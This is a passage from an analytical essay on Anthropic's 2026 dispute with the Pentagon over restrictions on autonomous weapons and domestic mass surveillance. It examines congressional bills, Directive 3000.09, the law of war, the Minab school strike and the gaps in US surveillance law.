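Amodei is less willing to compromise on surveillance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his January essay identifies four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategists have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, but he calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate".

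He argues that the law protected people partly because surveillance used to take so much work. His February statement notes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that this raises privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress oppose it. A single record may reveal very little, though an analyst with enough time could combine many of them into an account of one person's life. No agency had the staff to do that for everyone, but AI could do it "automatically and at massive scale".

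In the January essay, Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. In the past, officials would have struggled to sort through that many recordings. With AI, they could transcribe and interpret them all, then combine them into a picture of the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, might not apply to any of this.

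Amodei made the same case to Michael by email and added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Like the argument about weapons, this concern is about reliability, and a better model could resolve it. The larger objection would remain, because an official could still monitor the whole country with a model that collected exactly what they asked for.

This argument depends on the awkward concession that such surveillance may be legal. If it is, Amodei writes, that is "only because the law has not yet caught up". He is therefore asking the Pentagon to give up something that Congress may have allowed. If the law already forbade every practice that worried him, the restriction would have barely limited the department further. But if he was right, the "any lawful use" clause would have permitted the surveillance he feared, and his refusal made sense.

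The statement is vague about where mass surveillance begins. Amodei supports lawful counterintelligence, the work of finding foreign spies, which can involve examining Americans who have dealings with them. But he doesn't say how many people a search must cover before it becomes "mass" surveillance. Michael was entitled to a definition because he wanted to collect public information in bulk.

The surveillance restriction, however, has a plausible end point. Amodei wants legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect civil liberties against AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks lawmakers to stop the government from buying data in bulk for domestic surveillance. If Congress did so, Anthropic's contract term would be much less necessary, and elected politicians would have made the decision. A ban based on a model's unreliability has no comparable end point.

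The essay is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position in the talks. Amodei put domestic propaganda in the same category as mass surveillance, but it was not one of the two uses that the company insisted on restricting. Perhaps he thought the military was unlikely to want it, or that other rules covered it. Either way, the two restrictions came from a negotiation as well as from a theory about AI and tyranny.

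### A seller's right to decline

Anthropic could also defend its refusal without showing that either restriction was wise. In a free market, a company may refuse to sell its product for a particular use, and a customer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the choice of contractor was the Pentagon's prerogative, and the San Francisco court said that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

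The government has some power to override a seller's refusal. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. In his statement, Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential. Hegseth chose the designation, which did not oblige Anthropic to sell anything on the Pentagon's terms.

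In April, TechNet and three other trade associations, which represent software, internet and information technology companies, filed the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) in the Washington appeals court. Many of their members sell to the government and use Claude in their products or to help create them. The associations argue that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security. If an agency can do that, they write, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. They also accuse the Pentagon of violating Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make it alter an "expressive product".

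The associations had an interest in the case because the designation threatened their members' contracts. Their main arguments concern procurement and free speech. A company could accept all of them and still think Anthropic's two restrictions are foolish.

Former military leaders also supported the company, even though Trump had accused it of endangering American troops. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online record of the case, lists a brief submitted on Anthropic's side on 12 March by a group of former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force) and retired senior officers. Former national security officials, 149 former judges, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists also submitted briefs on Anthropic's side within a week. But the petition asked the court to strike down the designation, so these groups could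 support it without endorsing Anthropic's contract terms.

Some military figures had criticized the Pentagon's tactics before the designation. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reported one such criticism on the morning of the deadline. Republican and Democratic lawmakers also raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach that day, according to OPB.

Freedom of contract is a good defence against being forced to sell, but it doesn't settle which sales a company ought to refuse. A supplier with much worse motives could rely on it just as well, so Anthropic still needed its arguments about reliability and surveillance to persuade the Pentagon, or the public, that these particular limits were right.

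### Whether a defence contractor can plead conscience

Amodei ended his refusal by writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request. Some people objected to hearing this from a defence contractor. The Decoder noted that critics of the January essay pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract, while others accused the company of stoking fears to limit competition. In September The Intercept called the military's relationship with the four AI developers, including Anthropic, "intimate". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) takes its title from Pentagon officials' personal attacks on him.

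Anthropic has never claimed to oppose war, so the charge of hypocrisy is unfair. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracies must, at some level, match and outclass autocracies militarily, and he gives this as the reason for supplying AI to the armed forces. He also draws on this opposition to autocracy in refusing domestic mass surveillance, because a government that monitored its whole population would resemble the regimes it was meant to resist. Anthropic can consistently supply the military and refuse some uses, just as an army doctor can serve and still refuse to assist at a brutal interrogation.

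Anthropic made a weaker version of the plea in court, saying that giving up limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Any company can say this about any policy. Anthropic had also agreed to remove most of its other restrictions during the same negotiations, so it evidently did not consider all of its earlier limits essential. The argument is more convincing for the two restrictions it kept under threat.

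The money Anthropic risked by refusing is some evidence of its sincerity. According to Clearinghouse, the company told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Amodei also says that it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he wrote in January that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking up for policies the government opposed, so he had some reason to believe that the company could afford to stand by its principles.

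Amodei became more conciliatory after the Pentagon acted. In his 5 March statement, he said that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the department than differences, and he apologised for the tone of a leaked internal memo. The technology blog Techdirt was unimpressed, titling its response *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). But Amodei kept both restrictions, and he said in the same statement that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

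## The case for leaving the limits to Congress, and the charge that Anthropic's were too narrow

Many people who disliked the Pentagon's tactics did not want Anthropic to set the rules either. Legal scholars and members of Congress argued that legislation should set the limits on military AI. Other critics thought the two restrictions did not cover most of what they feared, and pointed to a missile strike that killed at least 120 children at a school in Iran.

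### Why a contract is a poor place for the rules

A week before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argued that the main problem was the negotiation itself. Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to work on national security at the Justice Department. He objected that a defense secretary and a start-up's chief executive were settling the terms by "bilateral haggling", with no democratic input and nothing to make the result last. He thought Anthropic was free to set conditions and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, but that the government should control how the military uses its tools. He wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly.

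Rozenshtein distrusted the Trump administration and found it easy to side with Anthropic against it. So he imagined a harder case in which a president in 2029 relies on xAI, which refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's admirers would want that president to be able to drop xAI. But if suppliers may set conditions, so may suppliers whose politics those admirers dislike. Rozenshtein added that even Anthropic's restrictions are debatable, since autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties. He thinks Congress is supposed to settle such disagreements.

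The Pentagon's recent dealings with AI companies support his complaint. It accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 and by the autumn was asking the company to remove them. OpenAI used social media to announce changes to its own deal after a public backlash, according to Lawfare, which calls this way of governing "regulation by contract". A comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) warned that contracts cannot replace governance frameworks that keep up with AI-enabled warfare. A supplier can also lose its protection without anyone breaking a promise. On a Lawfare podcast recorded on 2 March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might be relying in good faith on a departmental guideline about autonomous weapons that the Pentagon knew it could rewrite.

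His practical argument is that a refusal cannot bind the government, because the government will get an unrestricted model from someone else. A statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president. Congress already attaches conditions to weapons and intelligence collection. It could also specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public has to be told.

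Both sides of the dispute have reason to favor legislation. Michael complained that nobody had elected Amodei, and Amodei has asked lawmakers to restrict domestic surveillance. They would still disagree about what the law should contain.

### The bills of 2026

Congress started slowly. According to CFR, a foreign policy think tank, its visible contribution by 27 February was a letter in which four senators asked the two sides to keep talking. In March, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was writing a bill on both disputed uses. Several of his colleagues introduced their own bills between March and July.

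Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would ban autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation and ban the use of AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. But the secretary of defense could waive the weapons ban in writing, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). That would leave the decision with Hegseth, who had just told suppliers to drop their limits.

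Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, followed on 2 June with a bill that would also forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. Its weapons ban covers only "offensive" fully autonomous systems, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use* (2026). The wording seems to allow the missile interceptors and anti-drone lasers in Michael's hypotheticals.

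Another Democrat, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers nearly the same weapons as Anthropic's restriction.

Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defence spending and on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the bill that got furthest, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act, on 8 June. The Office of Senator Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) presents it as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insist on safeguards. The bill would require that operators be able to monitor any deployed AI system, notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. It would also ban mass surveillance of people inside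 the United States, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), while directing the Pentagon to use AI as fully as practicable.

Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that the requirement for human oversight and a manual override would last "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Amodei had similarly objected to autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, though his February statement named no threshold. The surveillance rule also protects a slightly different group from Anthropic's restriction, which mentioned only Americans. The rule would cover a foreign student in Ohio but might not cover an American living in Paris.

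Republicans joined in later. On 17 July, Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill that would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for any intentionally lethal strike by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A milder bipartisan Senate bill in October would require new reporting rules and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

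### What the annual defence bill took up

Few of these bills were likely to pass on their own. Their best chance was to be added to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year to set policy for the Pentagon. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the previous year's act ordered a steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing models. Those provisions govern how officials study and buy AI, but do not forbid any particular use.

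The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found that the committee's draft largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and borrows substantially from Kelly and Subramanyam's. The Republican majority accepted the draft. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but allow it to help target one.

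The draft would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and Liang describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's enthusiasm for them. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the department's existing directive that, Liang points out, has never been clearly defined. So the Pentagon might lawfully field a weapon that Anthropic's terms excluded, provided the weapon met the supervision and testing rules.

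Accounts of the surveillance provision are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That sounds broader than Anthropic's restriction, yet Liang considers the draft less specific than the rival Democratic bills. Both could be right, since government lawyers would have plenty of room to interpret a sweeping ban with few definitions.

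The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update its own directive and decide most of the details itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that it did nothing to strengthen human control. The difference between the House and Senate drafts became more important on 5 June, when Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to rewrite the directive within 90 days. Kelly's amendment to the Senate draft would effectively override that order by writing the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

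By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had got no further than the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 12 November, Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that members were still fighting over an unrelated provision. In early December, lawmakers were still deciding what to include. Drafts of the defence bill included several of the year's proposals, but Congress had not yet made any of them law.

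### Whether Congress can act in time

This delay is the main weakness in Rozenshtein's position. Hegseth's memo gave the department until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" clause in its contracts, and Trump's deadline for the new directive fell in early September. Both dates passed before the full Senate had voted on its rules. Slotkin admitted in March that "Congress is behind". Even after the Senate votes, the two chambers must agree on one text, as MeriTalk explains, and send it to Trump, who has ordered faster deployment of AI.

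A supplier's restriction can apply from the day both sides sign, so it can fill the gap while lawmakers argue. It may also prompt them to act sooner, as the Coons-Reed bill shows. This is a good argument for tolerating company limits for now, but not for relying on them permanently. They also need the customer's consent, which the Pentagon had withdrawn before any of these bills existed.

### What the two restrictions allowed

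Other critics thought Anthropic's limits covered too little. A commander could use Claude to find targets and plan an attack as long as a person made the final decision. Intelligence agencies could use it to surveil foreigners, whom the restriction on surveillance did not protect.

The restriction, which distinguishes between citizens and foreigners, is easier to defend as a safeguard for American democracy than as a general protection of privacy. Amodei can explain the distinction, since he fears repression at home and the Pentagon has far less power over people in Germany than over people in the United States. But when AI pieces together an account of someone's life from scattered records, it intrudes on a German's privacy as much as an American's.

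The charge about weapons became concrete on 28 February, when the United States began attacking Iran hours after Trump's order to stop using Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles (cited in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Central Command's Maven Smart System used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match them with weapons. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April.

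Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval amounts to a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, had similar worries about adding Claude to it. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't prove that anyone approved them carelessly, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. The public figures don't show how long a person spent on each one. But Chaudhry's point is still a problem for Amodei, who rejects autonomous weapons because models make mistakes. A human check only catches those mistakes if the person has the time and information to disagree, so his argument supports some limit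 on how hastily people may approve a model's suggestions, and neither of Anthropic's two restrictions included one.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, according to an Amnesty International report cited by The Next Web. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reports that officials told The New York Times a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, since the school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

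The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June. That month Trump said that the incident was still under investigation and that nobody had done it "on purpose", according to Amnesty International USA. The Senate committee's defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings.

There is no public evidence that Claude helped to select the school. Claude was part of the targeting system in use that day, so it could have played a role, and some commentators speculated that it had mistaken the school for a military site. But US officials told The New York Times that AI was probably not to blame, as the journalist Karen Hao noted on Science Friday. Their statement carries some weight because they had little reason to protect Anthropic, although they did have reason to defend the military's targeting software. It is also unknown whether the old data passed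 through Maven, who approved the strike, and what that person checked.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei called the Minab strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. But he said the use would not have violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision", a principle he thought the military had followed.

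The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know this if he didn't know what Claude had done. The objection is right about the strike itself, because he had no independent way to tell whether anyone had properly reviewed this target. He could only say what Anthropic's rules allowed, and perhaps how Maven normally works. But he was correct about the rules. The weapons restriction depended on who made the decision, so it permitted a disastrous strike on a school if a person had approved it. If stale data caused the disaster, a person working without AI could have made the same mistake.

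### Anthropic's defence of narrow limits

To some critics, Amodei's answer made the stand against autonomous weapons look hollow. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* contrasts the company's "seemingly principled stand" with the military's use of Claude in Iran. But Anthropic had never promised to keep Claude out of war. On the day the war began, Amodei called himself and his colleagues "patriotic Americans" committed to defending the country (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*).

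In the June interview, Amodei argued that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times. This is a reasonable defence against blaming a supplier for every bad strike, and it fits his view that the military, not a company, should run operations. To forbid mistaken or disproportionate attacks, Anthropic would have had to judge individual targets. Michael accused the company of wanting that power, and he would have been right if it had set such a rule.

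Anthropic could instead have banned all support for targeting. That rule would have been clear, and it would have satisfied people who want no part in killing. But it would have excluded much of the military work that Amodei considers necessary for democracies to match autocracies. The Pentagon was also unlikely to accept it, because it had already rejected two much smaller exceptions.

Procedural conditions would have avoided both difficulties. Anthropic could have asked for a minimum standard of human review, a record of what the model suggested, and a report when something went wrong, without judging any particular strike. The Senate committee's draft would similarly require records of how systems select targets and reports of failures. If these requirements cover targeting software like Maven as well as the weapons themselves, investigators of a future strike like Minab could find out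 what the model contributed.

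## Whether existing law already rules out the disputed uses

Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department did not want weapons without human involvement and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If the law already forbade both uses, Anthropic's two restrictions would not have limited the Pentagon any further, and an "any lawful use" clause would have protected the public equally well. But the clause would allow whichever of these uses the law permits.

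American law forbids some kinds of mass surveillance but does not forbid autonomous weapons. Amodei's main worry, though, was that an agency might buy records and have AI combine them, and the Pentagon's lawyers have already argued that buying such records needs no warrant.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 version, which applied during the talks with Anthropic, defines an autonomous weapon much as Anthropic's restriction did, as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once activated. A weapon that can attack without waiting for an operator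 counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous because the instruction is too general. Public debate tends to blur these categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Parnell's phrase "human involvement" doesn't match any of the directive's definitions.

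Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must be able to see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions off.

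Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before they enter service. They check the test plans at the first stage and the test results at the second, along with the legal review and the risk to anyone who is not a target. One of the three officials at the first stage is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also negotiated with Anthropic.

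A language model that nobody had tested for targeting should fail these conditions, so the directive addresses part of Amodei's worry about reliability. But it sets no maximum error rate, and neither did Amodei. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

### Why the directive is not a ban

American policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike, though many people believe it does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025), by a political scientist who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, lists this belief among the myths about the directive. The word "appropriate" in the directive lets the amount of human judgment vary with the weapon and the situation. For example, a commander might send drones to patrol 20 kilometres of coast for two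 hours and attack any missile launcher they find. Nobody would approve the individual strikes, but the commander would have chosen the place, the time and the type of target. The directive could permit this after testing and review, but Anthropic's restriction would have prevented Claude from being used for it.

The vagueness was deliberate. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, annotated the new text for a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023). He notes that the phrase about human judgment did not change and had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to make the phrase clearer.

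Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. The laser in Michael's story, which shoots down a drone swarm while soldiers sleep, fits this exemption almost exactly if someone is on duty to switch it off. Golden Dome may not qualify, because the exemption is for "local defense" and Golden Dome would shield the whole country.

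For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials, including Michael, may ask for the waiver. The directive's testing rules and the law of war still apply if the review is waived.

A future deputy secretary could also rewrite the whole document, since a deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed the 2023 version into effect. Trump ordered a rewrite in June through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the rewrite might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how a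 faster process would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that enemies would use accidents to deprive the United States of access to allies' bases and airspace.

The directive's safeguards can weaken even if its text stays the same. The directive relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, demand for autonomy is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth is setting up a command to run the military's scattered drone programmes, and that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, which Vincent obtained, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

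The directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out. It excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon. Software such as Maven, which suggests targets to a person, may therefore fall outside it, even though it can influence who gets hit. The directive does have specific testing rules for weapons that contain AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI at all.

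The directive is an internal policy, and Hegseth did not explain in his January memo whether a use that breaks departmental policy still counts as lawful. If such a use is lawful, an "any lawful use" clause would not commit the Pentagon to following even the current directive.

### What the law of war adds

American forces must obey the law of war whatever the directive says. They may attack only military targets, must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The directive repeats the general duty to obey this law and requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before the department buys or modifies it.

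None of these rules requires a person to approve every strike. The people who launch the weapon must be able to expect it to distinguish lawful targets from everyone else in that particular place. A drone that sometimes mistakes a bus for a troop carrier would be unlawful to release over a town, but might be lawful over a stretch of open sea that contained only enemy warships.

Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential to complying with the law of war. If that means judgment about each target, the law already forbids fully autonomous weapons nearly everywhere that civilians live. The Pentagon's directive instead puts the duty to comply on the people who authorise, direct and operate the weapon, and assumes that they can sometimes fulfil it through the decision to launch. The Pentagon's view seems closer to the existing rules, which mostly concern attacks and their effects. But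 weighing civilian harm against military advantage often depends on details that a commander can't know two hours before a strike, so the law probably rules out more autonomous attacks than supporters of these weapons would like.

The law of war therefore overlaps with Amodei's reliability argument, because it forbids using an unreliable weapon where civilians are at risk. But under the law, the Pentagon's own lawyers and commanders would decide whether the weapon is reliable enough, usually in private, and DefenseScoop notes that the department has revealed little about how it has applied the directive. Anthropic's restriction took that decision away from them, at least for Claude, and so removed an option that the Pentagon legally had.

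### How the law regulates surveillance

American surveillance law depends mainly on how and where an agency gets its information. It places far fewer limits on what the agency does with the information afterwards, which is where AI makes the biggest difference.

*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the gaps. It includes a brief supporting Anthropic that two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, submitted to the Washington appeals court in March. The brief deals only with surveillance, not weapons.

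Under the Fourth Amendment, the police usually need a judge's warrant for a search. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some records people share with a business, such as their bank or telephone company. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's phone location records. It was concerned that the police could effortlessly reconstruct anyone's past movements. In January 2026 the Court agreed to hear another location case, *United States v. Chatrie*. In both cases, the police demanded the records from a company rather than buying them.

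Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Section 702, added later, authorised the government to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to the ACLU and CDT, the programme had nearly 300,000 targets and collected hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans who were in touch with the targets. Analysts could search these communications for information about Americans without a warrant. Anthropic reportedly did not object to Claude being used on information from this kind of surveillance, so its idea of mass surveillance was narrower than the civil liberties groups'.

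Most American spying abroad takes place under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No court has to approve this spying, and a president can amend the order without asking Congress. The order is mainly about foreigners, but Americans' messages and phone records often pass through other countries or sit on servers there. Journalists reported in 2013 that the National Security Agency was gathering nearly five billion phone location records a day abroad, some of them from Americans' phones.

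None of this law directly addresses agencies that buy data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts the government when it demands records from phone and internet companies, but it doesn't stop the government from buying records from data brokers, businesses that compile and sell information from apps, websites and public records.

### Buying records and profiling millions of people

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of location and browsing records from 50 million American phones, then uses a model to write a profile of each owner.

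The Pentagon has bought data about Americans for years. In a January 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. According to the ACLU and CDT, five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, have bought access to records that can reveal which websites people visit. The military has also bought location data from a company that paid developers to include its tracking code in their apps, including ones for Muslim prayer, weather and dating. The Stored Communications Act does not apply to purchases from brokers, and the Pentagon says the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act doesn't either. The Pentagon's intelligence manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for their work, and it counts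 anything for sale as publicly available.

The Defense Intelligence Agency stored its American location data in a separate database and required approval to search it, but the approval came from the agency's own officials.

The records may not include names, so the model has to infer who owns each phone. This is easy when a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office. In a 2021 ruling against aerial surveillance in Baltimore, a federal appeals court said that a few points of someone's location history are almost always enough to identify them. None of the laws above requires a warrant to identify people this way from data the agency already has.

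The model then combines a person's movements, browsing and public posts into an account of their religion, health, friends and politics. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each profile, 50 million profiles would take over 4,000 years of full-time work, but a model could produce them quickly. The Constitution is most likely to apply at this step. *Carpenter* considered how much the government could learn from the records as a whole, and a judge could decide that a profile reveals too much to make without a warrant. The Baltimore ruling supports that view. But the city was gathering its own images, and the police in *Carpenter* had obtained the records by court order, so the government can argue that buying data is different. The Privacy Act of 1974 might also restrict these profiles, since it limits the files that agencies keep on Americans' political speech, but it has exceptions for law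 enforcement.

The law is clearer if officials act on a profile. An arrest still needs a legal basis, and punishing someone for their opinions would violate the First Amendment. But by then the agency has already made all 50 million profiles, and few of the people profiled will find out. The ACLU and CDT describe how investigators sometimes recreate a trail of evidence to hide where a case began. When people sue over surveillance, the government usually argues that they cannot prove it watched them, or that a trial would expose state secrets.

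No law clearly stops this programme before it harms someone. The Fourth Amendment might, but someone would have to get a case before a judge, and the court would have to extend *Carpenter* to purchased data.

### The government's answer

Government lawyers have defended purchases like these for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address buying data or collecting it for national security, and a senior Pentagon official told Congress in 2023 that the ruling did not require a court order. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has offered other reasons the ruling may not apply, including that the seller may be able to consent to the sale and that intelligence work may be a "special need" that doesn't require an ordinary warrant. The ACLU and CDT describe these positions in a court brief opposing them, citing official letters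 and memos.

The government also has a reasonable point that it may seem unfair to stop only the American military from using this data when advertisers and foreign intelligence services can buy much of it. Michael made a similar complaint about Anthropic's own use of public information. But the Constitution restrains the government more than private companies because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people. The director of national intelligence's own advisers recognised the problem in a 2022 report, writing that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had had that effect.

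The administration says that its commanders will protect civil liberties. Trump's June memorandum holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying privacy law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts this arrangement with oversight by outside regulators. A fact sheet on the memorandum, quoted by MeriTalk, promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Citizens also cannot enforce these assurances, because the memorandum states that it creates no legal rights against the government.

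The history of the Patriot Act gives some reason to distrust official readings of the law. One section let the government demand records "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. Government lawyers secretly decided that this covered records of almost every phone call in the country, reasoning that some might be useful one day. The public learned of this only when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked it in 2013. Officials could easily make a similar argument about AI, which can look for patterns nobody has thought of yet.

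Parnell was right that some mass surveillance is illegal, such as wiretapping the whole country without court orders. But if he meant that the law forbids everything an ordinary person would call mass surveillance, he was wrong, or at least far more confident than the Pentagon's own lawyers had reason to be.

### Three kinds of contract clause

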